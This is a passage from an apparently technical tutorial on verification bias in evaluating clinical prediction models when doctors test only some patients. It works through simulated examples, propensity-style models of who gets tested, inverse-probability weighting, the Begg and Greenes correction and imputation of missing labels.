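| Accuracy | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| AUROC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
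| Precision-recall area | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Calibration | Correct | Looks correct | Looks correct | Looks correct | Risk looks overestimated | Risk looks underestimated |

The results follow the rules, and the odds formula predicts the PPV in the last two columns. A PPV of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1. Halving the odds gives 1.5 to 1, or a PPV of 0.60, and doubling them gives 6 to 1, or a PPV of 0.86. The simulated values were 0.61 and 0.86.

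When testing depended on the label, accuracy was undistorted in this simulation only because sensitivity and specificity were both 0.75. Accuracy is the average of the two, weighted by the proportions of sick and healthy patients, so changing those proportions had no effect here.

Corbin and colleagues kept the model fixed at the true function, but a real developer would usually train the model, as well as evaluate it, on tested patients. When testing favours patients who turn out negative, a model trained on the visible labels would underestimate risk in the target population, yet look well calibrated when scored on similarly selected patients.

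The sizes of the errors are specific to the simulation, which made testing depend heavily on how hard a patient was to classify. A hospital's own error could be much smaller, but the simulation shows that selective testing alone can make the same model look mediocre (an AUROC of 0.68) or very good (0.91).

### Why the direction is hard to guess

Performance measured only on tested patients may understate or overstate how well a model performs on all patients. Tested patients may be harder cases, which would lower the measured performance, or they may resemble the patients the model learned from, which would raise it.

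In the 10,000-patient example, suppose doctors reversed their habits and tested 5% of patients with the risk factor and half of the others. This could happen if patients with the risk factor mostly had their tests at another hospital. Sensitivity among tested patients would then be 56.7% instead of 88.1%, specificity 89.4% instead of 69.8%, and PPV 13.9% instead of 34.0%. All three would be wrong in the opposite direction, although the patients and the model are the same.

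The direction of the distortion also depends on which group the model does well in. Selective testing would not distort the results of a second model with 80% sensitivity and specificity in both groups. With the original testing pattern, the first model seems to have better sensitivity than the second (88.1% against 80%) and worse specificity (69.8% against 80%). In the target population, both comparisons are reversed. A hospital that wanted to miss as few cases as possible would therefore choose the wrong model.

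In the study of 487 emergency patients with chest pain, the stress echocardiogram had a sensitivity of 74.1% among the 78 who then had an angiogram. Alonzo reports that a standard correction reduced this to 24.0% and raised specificity from 65.0% to 94.4%. The corrected sensitivity relies heavily on just 28 patients who had an angiogram after a negative echocardiogram. Of these, 15 had coronary disease, and the correction assumes the same proportion for all 407 patients with a negative result. If doctors chose the most worrying of those 407 patients for angiography, the true sensitivity would be higher than 24.0%.

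The prostate-specific antigen (PSA) test is a blood test for prostate cancer, and men with high levels are more likely to have a biopsy. Bradley, Palomaki and Gutman (2013), in *PCA3 Testing for the Diagnosis and Management of Prostate Cancer*, describe a study of men under 60 in which correction raised the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.86, so the test was better overall than it had seemed. At a cut-off of 4.1, correction lowered estimated sensitivity from 43% to 18% and the false positive rate from 22% to 2%, so that cut-off missed more cancers than it had seemed to. In a later study, where 64% of men had a biopsy, correction hardly changed the AUROC (from 0.682 to 0.678). Bradley and colleagues suspected that some of the first study's large difference might come from how it modelled cancer in men without biopsies.

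*Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing* predicts that AI models for thyroid nodules will look better than they are. Usually only nodules that surgeons remove have a definite diagnosis, and doctors tend to leave the probably benign ones in place. According to the review, this should raise positive predictive value and lower negative predictive value. These predictions are based on who has surgery, and the review includes no measurements of how the models performed on the nodules left in place.

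Schubert and colleagues trained three ECG models on emergency patients who had undergone cardiac catheterization, a procedure that lets doctors examine the coronary arteries. The models had AUROCs of 0.740 to 0.770 for predicting which of these patients would get a stent or bypass operation. Among untested patients, who had neither catheterization nor a stress test, the models' AUROCs for predicting serious cardiac events within 30 days were 0.381 to 0.478, so patients with higher scores tended to have fewer events.

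They propose that patients with normal-looking ECGs are sent for catheterization only when something else is worrying, such as symptoms or a blood result. Normal-looking ECGs can then be associated with disease among tested patients, and a model that learns this association will overestimate risk in untested patients with normal ECGs. The two sets of AUROCs measure different outcomes, so the difference between them does not measure verification bias. Even so, AUROCs below 0.5 are a serious warning about using these models on untested patients.

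### Why a larger sample does not help

Collecting more records reduces random error but not selection bias if doctors keep ordering tests in the same way. In the 10,000-patient example, 210 tested patients have the disease, which gives a 95% confidence interval for sensitivity of about 84% to 93%. With a hundred times as many patients and the same testing habits, the interval would shrink to 87.7% to 88.5%. Both intervals exclude the true sensitivity of 76.7%, but the narrower one makes the estimate look more reliable.

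Survey researchers have a formula for the error in an average. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, write it as

$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}} \times \sigma$$

Here *N* is the population size and *n* is the number of people with data. The standard deviation σ measures how much the quantity varies between people, and ρ is the correlation between having data and its value. Sample size matters only as a fraction of the population.

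Accuracy is an average, so the formula applies to it directly. In the 10,000-patient example, the three factors are about −0.13, 2.5 and 0.36, so accuracy among the 1,400 tested patients is about 12 percentage points too low. The first factor, the correlation between having a test and being correctly classified, is easy to overlook, but a simple random sample of only nine patients would typically give an error no larger than this one. Gathering records on a million patients with the same pattern of testing would not reduce the error, because none of the three factors would change.

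Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues studied a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week. By May 2021, it overestimated the share of American adults with at least one dose of a COVID-19 vaccine by 17 percentage points compared with official counts. In April, its estimate was no more accurate than one from a random sample of about 10 people. A survey with roughly 1,000 responses per round and more careful recruitment was much closer to the official figures. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) adds that if the sampled fraction and the correlation stay fixed, the error measured in standard errors grows with the square root of the sample size. The sensitivity error above is about 5 standard errors with 10,000 patients and 51 with a million.

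Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, also found that bias can grow without a loss of data. They used real characteristics of intensive care patients but simulated the outcomes and the testing. They made older patients, who were at higher risk, progressively less likely to have a label, while keeping the total number of labels roughly constant. An estimate that ignored selective testing increasingly overstated the model's error. In a second experiment with real laboratory orders, they could not calculate the bias because the patients without orders had no results to compare with the predictions.

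More tests help if they include patients the doctors did not test. Testing 1,000 of the 10,000 patients at random would usually give an accuracy estimate within about two percentage points of the true value, with 400 fewer tests than the doctors ordered.

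## Estimating the probability that a patient is tested

A tested patient can represent similar patients who had no test, provided the analyst knows how many there are. In the 10,000-patient example, doctors tested half of the patients with the risk factor, so each tested patient in that group represents two patients. They tested 5% of the patients without it, so each tested patient in that group represents 20. The correction depends only on these two probabilities, which the analyst can find by counting the tested and untested patients in each group.

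Counting stops working when doctors respond to many things at once. Sixty yes-or-no facts about a patient can combine in about a billion billion ways, so almost every combination would contain nobody. Analysts instead fit a measurement-probability model, which estimates

$$e(Z) = P(M=1 \mid Z)$$

where *Z* is the recorded information and *M* is 1 for a tested patient. The model predicts what doctors did, which the hospital's records show for every patient, so it has no missing labels of its own. Statisticians who compare treatments use the same kind of model to estimate each patient's chance of receiving a treatment, which they call a propensity score. Much of the advice on building measurement-probability models comes from their work.

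### Choosing the population and the unit

The first step is to list everyone in the target population, whether or not they had the tests. In the New York study, Jethani and colleagues built this list from adults' outpatient visits between January 2013 and September 2021, including physicals, annual exams, walk-ins, follow-ups and prenatal appointments. People with no such visit are not on the list, so the correction cannot represent them.

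*Cohort design and natural language processing to reduce bias* recommends building such a list from people who receive regular primary care. Their routine check-ups produce data even when they are well, so testing should depend less on illness. But the evaluation then applies only to people with regular care, who may not be the hospital's target population.

The analyst also has to decide whether to count patients or visits. The New York sample contains one random visit per patient. Jethani and colleagues marked a visit as tested if it produced both an ECG and an HbA1c result, as 1.0% of visits did. Their model therefore estimates the chance that a randomly chosen visit included both tests, which is lower than the chance that the patient ever had them.

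Suppose two patients each have a 10% chance of being tested at each visit. One makes a single visit and the other makes ten. The chance of at least one test is 10% for the first and 65% for the second. If the evaluation includes everyone who was ever tested, using 10% for both gives the second patient far too much weight.

This could have affected the New York evaluation, which used 34,106 tested visits by 30,593 patients, not just the visits in the random sample. During training, the researchers weighted visits so that each patient in the dataset counted equally, but frequent visitors would still have had more chances to enter the dataset. How much this matters depends on whether the diabetes model works differently for them.

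The researchers use a separate model for outpatients who already had an ECG, which estimates only the chance of an HbA1c test. About 15% of those with no history of diabetes had the test, so a tested patient in this group represents about seven people on average, compared with about a hundred among all outpatients.

A hospital might instead use its model only on patients whom doctors have not tested. The measurement-probability model stays the same, but the weight changes from 1/*e* to (1 − *e*)/*e*, which *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) calls the inverse odds of having a label. If doctors tested 20% of similar patients, each tested patient represents five patients in the whole population, four of whom were not tested, so the weight drops from 5 to 4.

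### Using only what was known before the order

The New York model had about 60 predictors, which the researchers included because they could inform a doctor's decision to order the tests:

- age, sex, race, ethnicity, body mass index, blood pressure, smoking and physical activity
- family history of diabetes and cardiovascular disease
- earlier HbA1c, cholesterol and triglyceride results
- earlier diagnoses, such as high blood pressure, heart failure and complications of diabetes
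- symptoms at the visit, such as thirst, weight loss, chest pain and dizziness
- current drugs for diabetes and heart disease, and corticosteroids

Anything recorded after the order could be a consequence of the test. For example, a doctor might prescribe metformin, a diabetes drug, after seeing a high HbA1c result. If the model used that prescription as a predictor, it would estimate that newly diagnosed patients had been almost certain to be tested. Their weights would then be too small, and diabetes would seem rarer than it is.

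In their Stanford models of laboratory results, Corbin and colleagues used only information available when the doctor placed the order: all earlier diagnoses, drug and procedure orders from the previous 28 days, and laboratory results from the previous 14 days. Untested patients have no order time, so a model that estimates the probability of testing needs a cut-off that exists for every patient, such as the start of the visit.

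Doctors consider symptoms when ordering tests, but the New York study identified symptoms from diagnosis codes entered during the same visit. A doctor who orders an ECG may enter a code for chest pain to justify the order, yet leave out the code for a patient whose chest pain seems harmless. The model would then overestimate how often doctors test patients with chest pain, because it would count some untested patients with chest pain as not having it.

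### Which variables belong in the model

The most important variables are those related to both testing and the missing values. Leaving one out can make the correction useless, as Schubert and colleagues found when they simulated patients with a disease that sometimes left no trace on the ECG. The simulated doctors ordered tests based partly on the ECG and partly on a clinical sign, which was present in 90% of patients whose disease didn't show on the ECG and 10% of the others.

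In the simulation, a model trained on tested patients ranked the untested ones worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.378. Weighting the training data by probabilities of testing estimated from the ECG input alone made no difference. Weighting by the true probabilities, which also depended on the clinical sign, raised the AUROC to 0.638. The simulation concerned training, but weights that omit a reason for testing can also fail in an evaluation.

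Other variables mainly affect the precision of the estimate. *Variance reduction in randomised trials by inverse probability weighting* describes their effects in studies of treatment, and the table shows what the same reasoning implies for testing.

| What the variable predicts | Example | Effect of including it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and the missing values | Frequent urination | Reduces bias |
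| The missing values only | A risk marker that doctors ignore | Usually improves precision |
| Testing only | Whether the clinic can draw blood | Usually reduces precision |

The 10,000-patient example illustrates the last row. Suppose half the patients in each risk group attend a clinic that draws blood on site, and that which clinic they attend is unrelated to their health or to how well the clinical model works. Doctors at the clinics that draw blood on site test 90% of patients with the risk factor and 9% of the others. Doctors at the remaining clinics test 10% and 1%. Overall, doctors still test 50% of patients with the risk factor and 5% of the others.

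If the model of testing probability leaves out the clinic, the performance estimate is correct on average, and the 1,400 tested patients provide about as much precision as 610 equally weighted ones. Adding the clinic gives the same answer on average, but some patients then have a weight of 100, and the precision falls to that of about 220 equally weighted patients.

Including a variable that affects only testing can also increase bias if the record lacks another reason for testing. *The effects of tv/video viewing hours on later ADHD symptoms* excludes such variables from its propensity model for this reason. For example, two clinics might each have 1,000 patients with identical records, 10% of whom have diabetes. The first clinic tests 90% of its patients, whether or not they look unwell. The second tests mainly patients who look unwell, as in the earlier example, so 17% of its 261 tested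 patients have diabetes.

Among the pooled tested patients, 11.6% have diabetes. Including the clinic in the model gives patients at the second clinic much larger weights and raises the estimate to 13.6%. The true figure is 10%, so adding the clinic more than doubles the error.

However, the clinic belongs in the model if its patients are sicker than average as well as more likely to be tested. Only someone who knows how the hospital works can tell whether that is the case.

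Automatic variable selection is a poor substitute for this knowledge. Stepwise regression, for example, adds or removes variables according to how well they predict testing. *Developing and Applying the Propensity Score to Make Causal Inferences* warns that such methods can drop a variable that is weakly related to treatment but strongly related to the outcome. In a model of who gets an HbA1c test, that variable might be family history of diabetes, if it only slightly affects testing.

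### Fitting the model and checking its probabilities

Jethani and colleagues set aside a fifth of the patients and fitted the model to the rest using XGBoost, which builds gradient-boosted trees. Each tree is a short series of questions, such as whether the patient is over 50 and has high blood pressure. The program adds trees one at a time, each correcting some of the errors left by the earlier ones, and converts the sum of their outputs into a probability. Because a tree can combine several questions, the effect of one variable can depend on another. This is useful for HbA1c tests, which doctors usually order to monitor treatment in patients with known diabetes but to look for disease in other patients.

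The researchers chose the program's settings by five-fold cross-validation. They divided the training patients into five parts, fitted the model to four and scored it on the fifth, then repeated this until they had scored it on every part. They kept the settings that gave the largest area under the precision-recall curve.

That area measures how well the model ranks tested visits above untested ones, which is not the model's main purpose. *Using Propensity Scores for Causal Inference* states that the aim of a propensity model is to balance the groups, and that the model that best predicts treatment is not necessarily the best one. In the example of clinics that draw blood, adding the clinic raises the measurement-probability model's AUROC from 0.80 to 0.89 but makes the corrected estimate less precise. If doctors tested patients at random, the ideal model would have an AUROC of 0.5. An AUROC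 of 1 would mean that tested and untested patients did not overlap, so no weighting could make one group represent the other.

Calibration matters more because each weight is one divided by an estimated probability. The researchers checked calibration on patients they had set aside, and the estimated probabilities closely matched the actual share of visits with both tests.

Small errors in the estimated probability can still matter when testing is rare. If a model estimates a 1% chance of testing for patients whose true chance is 0.5%, they get a weight of 100 instead of 200. The same half-point error at 50% would barely change the weight. Doubling every probability would be harmless because the weights would keep the same proportions, but an error confined to some patients changes their share of the weighted sample. It is therefore useful to check calibration closely at the lowest probabilities.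 In the New York study, differences between estimates below 2% did not affect the weights because the researchers raised all such estimates to 2%.

Good calibration does not prove that the model includes the right variables. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients with identical records, doctors tested 261, so a model that gives everyone a 26.1% chance of being tested is perfectly calibrated. But it gives every tested patient the same weight, which leaves the estimated prevalence of diabetes at 17% when the true prevalence is 10%.

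### When the predictors have gaps

A model that estimates the probability of testing needs predictor values for every patient, but untested patients often have sparse records. In the New York sample, body mass index was missing for 23% of patients, race for 38%, HDL cholesterol for 86% and ethnicity for 87%. About 82% had no HbA1c value.

Jethani and colleagues filled in missing values by imputation with chained equations, to mimic a clinician's ability to make decisions with the information available. This method starts with a rough guess for each missing value, predicts each variable in turn from all the others, and repeats the cycle to improve the guesses.

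Estimating missing values makes sense for body mass index, because a doctor can see roughly how heavy a patient is even if nobody has recorded it. It makes less sense for an earlier HbA1c result. If the model fills in 5.6%, it uses a value the doctor never saw, and the doctor may have ordered the test because the patient had never had one.

Another option is to tell the model which values are missing. *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026), a study of Parkinson's disease and similar conditions, includes indicators of missing values in its representation of each patient's record. It also uses the available information to estimate whether the diagnosis was observed. It still matters when values were recorded, because a complete record could be a result of the test order. For example, a nurse might fill in a patient's smoking history only because the doctor has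 ordered a full set of tests.

An analyst can also weight for the missing reference test and impute smaller gaps in the other data. *Combining Multiple Imputation and Inverse-Probability Weighting* develops this approach for studies that include only people with reasonably complete data. It weights those people by the inverse of their probability of being included and imputes their remaining missing values. Both the weighting and the imputation have to be right.

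### Chains of decisions

*Adjusting for selection bias due to missing data* criticizes standard weighting and imputation for generally ignoring how the decisions of patients, providers and health systems interact. One solution is to model the visit, the ECG and the blood test separately and multiply the probabilities:

$$P(\text{all three}) = P(\text{visit}) \times P(\text{ECG} \mid \text{visit}) \times P(\text{HbA1c} \mid \text{visit, ECG})$$

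If 60% of people with similar records visit the clinic, 10% of those who visit have an ECG, and 15% of those who have an ECG also have an HbA1c test, the probability that a patient visits and has both tests is 0.9%. The probability of each step depends on the patient's record and can have its own predictors, such as distance from the clinic for the visit and chest pain for the ECG.

The probability that a patient gets a later test can also depend on what doctors learned from an earlier one. Suppose that 1,000 patients with identical records visit a clinic, and 20% of them would have an abnormal ECG. Doctors record an ECG in 200, of which 40 are abnormal. They then order an HbA1c test for half of the patients with an abnormal ECG and 5% of those with a normal one, so 20 patients with abnormal ECGs and eight with normal ones have both tests.

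A single model based on the record gives all 28 patients the same 2.8% probability of being tested. Weighting patients by the inverse of that probability would make it seem that 71% of the population (20 of 28) has an abnormal ECG. Using two separate models and multiplying their probabilities gives 10% (20% × 50%) for the 20 patients with an abnormal ECG and 1% (20% × 5%) for the other eight. The 20 patients then correctly represent 200 people, and the eight represent 800.

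Jethani and colleagues modelled having both tests as one event, using only the patient's record. Their correction for all outpatients therefore assumes that, among patients with the same record, the ECG result does not affect who has an HbA1c test. This is probably close to true, since doctors don't normally use an ECG to look for diabetes, but an abnormal ECG could lead to a wider check-up.

Studies with repeated measurements often estimate the probability that a patient is tested by multiplying the probabilities of successive steps. In *Adherence to antiretroviral therapy and drug resistance impact evolving viral suppression*, Vreeman, Nyandiko and colleagues (2026) followed 692 Kenyan children with HIV, some of whom lacked results from one or both of two planned blood samples. For the second sample, they multiplied the probabilities of a viral load result from the first sample, a return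 visit, and a viral load result from the second. Their models used the children's earlier viral loads and characteristics at enrolment. They had to assume that these explained who was missing at every step, an assumption called sequential missingness at random.

A chain of tests can also branch. *The FEES Dysphagia Index* (Werner, Sanchez-Garcia and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,943 neurology patients in Aachen, Germany, whose doctors had used a thin camera to watch them swallow. Patients could receive up to four foods in this order: puree, thin liquid, thickened liquid and solid food. The examiner left out foods that seemed unsafe or unnecessary, and only about a quarter of patients tried all four.

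Werner and colleagues fitted a separate model for each decision about whether to move on, first from puree to thin liquid and then from thin liquid to thickened liquid or solid food. The models used age, sex, diagnosis, frailty, ability to manage self-care, and how safely the patient had swallowed the earlier foods. The earlier swallowing results are useful because the examiner had just seen them when deciding what to try next.

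The weights were unstable for one branch, the decision about thickened liquid, which only 35% of the later patients had. On a swallowing safety scale from 0 to 100, the weighted average was 65.7 with this branch and 74.1 without it. The researchers report that the unweighted average was within 1% of the weighted one in both analyses, but no single number can be that close to both 65.7 and 74.1. The two comparisons must have used different unweighted averages, so they are weak evidence that the choice of model made no difference.

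The researchers also cite their models' good discrimination as a reason to expect little bias from unrecorded influences. Good discrimination cannot establish this, because a model can predict most decisions well and still omit an unrecorded influence, such as a cough that made an examiner stop.

When a decision is split into steps, the errors in each step's estimated probability multiply too. If each of three probabilities is 20% too high, their product is 73% too high. *Sensitivity analysis for nonignorable missing values in blended analysis framework* (2025), a study of weight-loss surgery, uses weights for only some steps and imputes the missing values at others.

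### Changes over time and between clinics

Doctors' testing habits change over time. *Variation in methods, results and reporting in electronic health record-based studies*, a review of research on gout, advises researchers to consider changes in guidelines, payment and policy, which can all affect who gets tested. Werner and colleagues found that even in a single department with a standard procedure, the share of patients given thickened liquid fell from 43.8% in 2013–2018 to 35.3% in 2021–2025. They left out 2019 and 2020 because the COVID-19 pandemic had changed referrals and restricted the examination. Probabilities estimated from the first period would be about a quarter too high, on average, for similar patients in the second.

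The New York data came from a health system with more than 300 locations and covered almost nine years, including the first 18 months of the pandemic. The predictors included neither the date nor the clinic. If doctors tested 0.5% of a certain kind of patient in 2014 and 1.5% in 2020, a model without the date might estimate 1% for both years. Patients from 2020 would then count three times as much as those from 2014, which would distort the results if the diabetes model worked better in one year than the other.

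The study's calibration check could not reveal such an error, because the held-out patients came from the same years and clinics as the rest. Fitting the model to earlier years and checking it on a later one would be more informative. Corbin and colleagues divided their data this way for the laboratory models, training on 2015–2018 and testing on 2020. An analyst can also draw a separate calibration curve for each year and clinic.

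If clinics differ both in how often they test and in the patients they see, the model can include each clinic's own testing rate. Small clinics may have too few tested patients for a reliable rate. The gout review mentions random-effects models, which address this by pulling each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, most strongly for clinics with little data.

### Modelling the wrong event

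The model has to predict the event that determines whether a patient enters the evaluation. If the evaluation includes only patients with a test result, predicting who had a test ordered is not enough, because some patients never go for the blood draw, and predicting who has the disease is even less suitable.

Zhai, Che and colleagues (2026), in *Opportunistic screening data for early prediction of GDM in Northern Chinese women*, made this substitution. They predicted gestational diabetes (high blood sugar first detected in pregnancy) from body measurements taken in the early months. All 534 women in the study later had the reference test, a series of blood samples before and after a sugary drink. Of these women, 177 (33%) had the condition, much more than the 10% the researchers assumed for the target population, so they used inverse-probability weighting to correct for the difference.

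The researchers, however, calculated propensity scores by comparing women who had gestational diabetes with women who did not, so the scores estimated the chance of having the disease, not the chance of being tested or of joining the study. They also checked that the two groups' scores overlapped and concluded that the data met the positivity condition. But positivity requires every kind of woman to have some chance of being included, and comparing participants with and without the disease cannot establish that.

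If disease status were the only thing that affected who joined, the researchers would not need a propensity model. They could give each woman with gestational diabetes a weight of 0.30 (10% divided by 33%) and each woman without it a weight of 1.35 (90% divided by 67%). These weights would correct PPV and calibration, while sensitivity, specificity and AUROC would need no correction. If other characteristics also affected who joined, the researchers would need data on women who did not take part.

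Weighting by the chance of disease can weaken the differences that the model is meant to learn, because typical cases count for less than unusual ones. Under the usual formula for treatment studies, a woman with gestational diabetes would count as 0.125 if her estimated risk were 80% and as 0.5 if it were 20%. The study is not evidence about correcting for selective test ordering, whatever its value for predicting gestational diabetes.

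*LEEP excision depth is not independently associated with margin positivity* (2026) models the right event, which is whether a patient's test result is on record. The study covers women who had surgery for precancerous changes of the cervix, some of whom had no later test for the virus that causes these changes. It estimated each woman's chance of having a recorded result from the depth of the surgery, her age, the severity of the changes and her virus type before surgery. Weighting based on these estimates hardly changed the association between depth and a later positive test (the odds ratio for each extra 3 mm was 0.78 with weighting and 0.80 without). That could mean that missing results caused little bias, or that the four variables were too few to explain why results were missing.

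## Weighting tested patients to represent everyone

An analyst who has estimated every patient's probability of being tested can correct the evaluation by giving each tested patient a weight of one divided by that probability. This method, inverse-probability weighting (IPW), comes from survey statistics, where Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published it in 1952.

### The argument and its proof

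As before, *s* is the score that one patient contributes. It depends on the inputs *X* and the label *Y*, so the hospital knows it only for tested patients. The argument for weighting has three premises:

1. Independence: among patients with the same recorded information *Z*, testing is unrelated to *X* and *Y*.
2. Positivity: every kind of patient in the target population has some chance of being tested, so *P*(*M* = 1 | *Z*) is never zero.
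3. Correct probabilities: the analyst's estimate *e*(*Z*) equals the true *P*(*M* = 1 | *Z*).

If all three hold, then

$$E[s] = E\left[\frac{M\,s}{e(Z)}\right]$$

The left side is the average score in the whole target population. The right side uses scores only from tested patients, because *M* is 0 for everyone else.

The proof takes three steps. Positivity makes the division possible. Averaging first over patients who share the same *Z*, and then over all values of *Z*, gives

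$$E\left[\frac{M\,s}{e(Z)}\right] = E\left[\frac{E[M\,s \mid Z]}{e(Z)}\right]$$

By independence, tested patients with a given *Z* have the same average score as all patients with that *Z*. The average of the product is therefore the product of the averages:

$$= E\left[\frac{P(M=1 \mid Z)\;E[s \mid Z]}{e(Z)}\right]$$

If the probabilities are correct, *P*(*M* = 1 | *Z*) and *e*(*Z*) cancel:

$$= E\big[E[s \mid Z]\big] = E[s]$$

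Jethani and colleagues derive the same identity by splitting the average into tested and untested patients. They show that weighting each tested patient by (1 − *e*)/*e* makes the tested patients represent the untested ones. Each tested patient also counts once for themselves, so their total weight is 1 + (1 − *e*)/*e* = 1/*e*.

The proof doesn't depend on the clinical model being accurate, so weighting works equally well for good and bad models. But independence can fail if doctors order tests for reasons that aren't recorded, and positivity fails if they never test some group of patients. A better estimate of *e*(*Z*) cannot fix either problem.

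### Weighted performance measures

Sensitivity is a ratio of two averages: the share of the population that is both sick and flagged, divided by the share that is sick. The identity applies to each average separately. Let *w* be a patient's weight, 1/*e*(*Z*), and let *A* be 1 if the model flags the patient and 0 if it does not. With every sum running over tested patients only,

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\sum w\,Y A}{\sum w\,Y} \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{\sum w\,(1-Y)(1-A)}{\sum w\,(1-Y)} \qquad \text{PPV} = \frac{\sum w\,Y A}{\sum w\,A}$$

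To check calibration, the analyst groups patients by predicted risk and compares two weighted averages within each group:

$$\text{predicted} = \frac{\sum w\,f(X)}{\sum w} \qquad \text{observed} = \frac{\sum w\,Y}{\sum w}$$

The AUROC compares pairs of patients, one with the condition and one without, and an evaluation can use a pair only if doctors tested both people. If doctors decide about each patient separately, the chance that they test both is the product of the two probabilities. Each pair therefore carries the product of two weights:

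$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j w_i w_j\, Y_i (1-Y_j)\, C_{ij}}{\sum_i \sum_j w_i w_j\, Y_i (1-Y_j)}$$

Here *C* is 1 if patient *i* has a higher predicted risk than patient *j*, 0.5 if the risks are equal, and 0 otherwise. Corbin and colleagues instead draw a weighted ROC curve and measure the area under it, which gives the same answer if straight lines join the points.

The earlier five-patient example had predicted risks of 0.7 and 0.2 for the two sick patients and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 for the three healthy ones. The model ordered four of the six pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.67. Now suppose the sick patient at 0.2 has a weight of 20 because similar patients are rarely tested, and everyone else has a weight of 2. The three pairs that include the sick patient at 0.7 count as 4 each (2 × 2), and all are correct. The three pairs that include the patient at 0.2 count as 40 each (20 ×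 2), and only one is correct. That one patient's large weight lowers the AUROC to 52/132, or 0.39, which is worse than chance.

### The 10,000-patient example, corrected

In the 10,000-patient example, doctors tested half of the patients with the risk factor and 5% of the others, so the weights are 2 and 20.

| Measure | Tested patients | Weighted calculation | Weighted result |
|---|---|---|---|
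| Prevalence | 15.0% | (200×2 + 10×20) / (1,000×2 + 400×20) = 600/10,000 | 6.0% |
| Sensitivity | 88.1% | (180×2 + 5×20) / (200×2 + 10×20) = 460/600 | 76.7% |
| Specificity | 69.8% | (480×2 + 351×20) / (800×2 + 390×20) = 7,980/9,400 | 84.9% |
| PPV | 34.0% | (180×2 + 5×20) / (500×2 + 44×20) = 460/1,880 | 24.5% |
| Negative predictive value | 97.1% | (480×2 + 351×20) / (500×2 + 356×20) = 7,980/8,120 | 98.3% |
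| Accuracy | 72.6% | (660×2 + 356×20) / (1,000×2 + 400×20) = 8,440/10,000 | 84.4% |

Every weighted result equals the value for the whole population. Weighting brings the AUROC of the version that reports four risks from 0.81 back to 0.84. In the version that reports two risks, 34.0% of the tested patients with a predicted risk of 24.5% had the disease. Weighting lowers this figure to 24.5%, so the model no longer seems to underestimate risk.

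The match is exact because the tested patients in the example are perfectly typical of their groups. Real samples vary, and the weighted sensitivity depends heavily on the ten tested patients who have the disease without the risk factor. The model flags five of them, and those five represent 100 patients. If it had flagged three, the weighted sensitivity would have been 70.0%, and if it had flagged seven, 83.3%. The unweighted sensitivity would have been 87.1% with three flagged and 89.0% with seven.

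### Why analysts normalize the weights

There are two ways to calculate a weighted average such as accuracy. Taken literally, the identity says to add up the weighted scores and divide by *N*, the number of patients in the target population. Corbin and colleagues divide by the sum of the weights instead, which is called normalizing:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\sum w\,s}{\sum w}$$

The two denominators are equal on average but can differ in any one sample. Suppose doctors test 440 of the patients without the risk factor instead of 400, and the model is still right about 89% of them. At a weight of 20, these patients represent 8,800 people, although the group has only 8,000. Dividing by 10,000 gives an accuracy of 91.5%. Dividing by the sum of the weights, 10,800, gives 84.7%, much closer to the true 84.4%. For a model that was right about everyone, dividing by 10,000 would give an impossible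 accuracy of 108%. Dividing by the sum of the weights always gives a result between the lowest and highest individual scores.

Normalizing can make the accuracy estimate much more precise. If doctors tested each patient independently with a probability of either 50% or 5%, depending on the patient, the 95% margin of error for accuracy would be about 7 percentage points without normalizing and about 3 with it. Normalizing introduces a slight bias, which becomes negligible in large samples. The formulas for sensitivity, specificity, PPV and AUROC already have sums of weights in their denominators, so they need no further adjustment.

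### The Begg and Greenes correction

Begg and Greenes's 1983 correction for verification bias uses Bayes' rule instead of explicit weights. It starts from the fact that the new test's result is known for everyone in the study, even though disease status is not. In the present notation,

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{P(Y=1 \mid A=1)\,P(A=1)}{P(Y=1 \mid A=1)\,P(A=1) + P(Y=1 \mid A=0)\,P(A=0)}$$

The analyst uses all patients to estimate the share of positive and negative results, and the verified patients to estimate the risk of disease given each result.

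In the chest pain study that Alonzo describes, 43 of the 50 verified patients with a positive echocardiogram had coronary disease. At the same rate, 68.8 of all 80 patients with a positive result would have it. Among the verified patients with a negative result, 15 of 28 had the disease, which scales to 218 of all 407. Dividing 68.8 by the estimated total of 286.8 cases gives the corrected sensitivity of 24.0%.

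Weighting gives the same answer. Each verified patient with a positive result has a weight of 80/50, or 1.6, and each with a negative result 407/28, or 14.5. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, a study of breast cancer diagnosis, describes the correction as filling in a table. The analyst uses the proportions among verified patients to estimate how many unverified patients have the disease, then computes accuracy as if everyone had been verified.

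If verification also depends on other recorded information, the analyst has to do the calculation separately for each group of patients who share that information, then add up the results. In the 10,000-patient example, a correction that used only the model's flag would estimate a sensitivity of 72.9% and a prevalence of 8.8%, while the true figures are 76.7% and 6.0%. Calculating separately for patients with and without the risk factor gives the true figures.

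The correction needs the model's output for every patient, tested or not. The New York researchers could have used it for outpatients who already had an ECG, from which their neural network can estimate risk, but not for all outpatients, because most have no ECG. Weighting, by contrast, needs only *Z* for the untested patients.

### Predicting the missing labels

Begg and Greenes's correction works for a yes-or-no result. Alonzo and Pepe (2005), in *Assessing accuracy of a continuous screening test*, describe four methods for tests that give a number, and these also suit models that predict a risk. One is inverse-probability weighting. Two others replace the model of testing with a disease model, which estimates

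$$r = P(Y=1 \mid f(X), Z)$$

for each patient from the predicted risk and the rest of the record. The analyst fits the disease model to tested patients. This is legitimate if the label is unrelated to testing among patients with the same predicted risk and record.

Full imputation uses the estimated probability *r* in place of the label for everyone, including patients whose label is known. With the sums now running over all patients,

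$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\sum A\,r}{\sum r}$$

Mean score imputation keeps the real label where there is one and uses *r* only for untested patients:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\sum A\,[M Y + (1-M)\,r]}{\sum [M Y + (1-M)\,r]}$$

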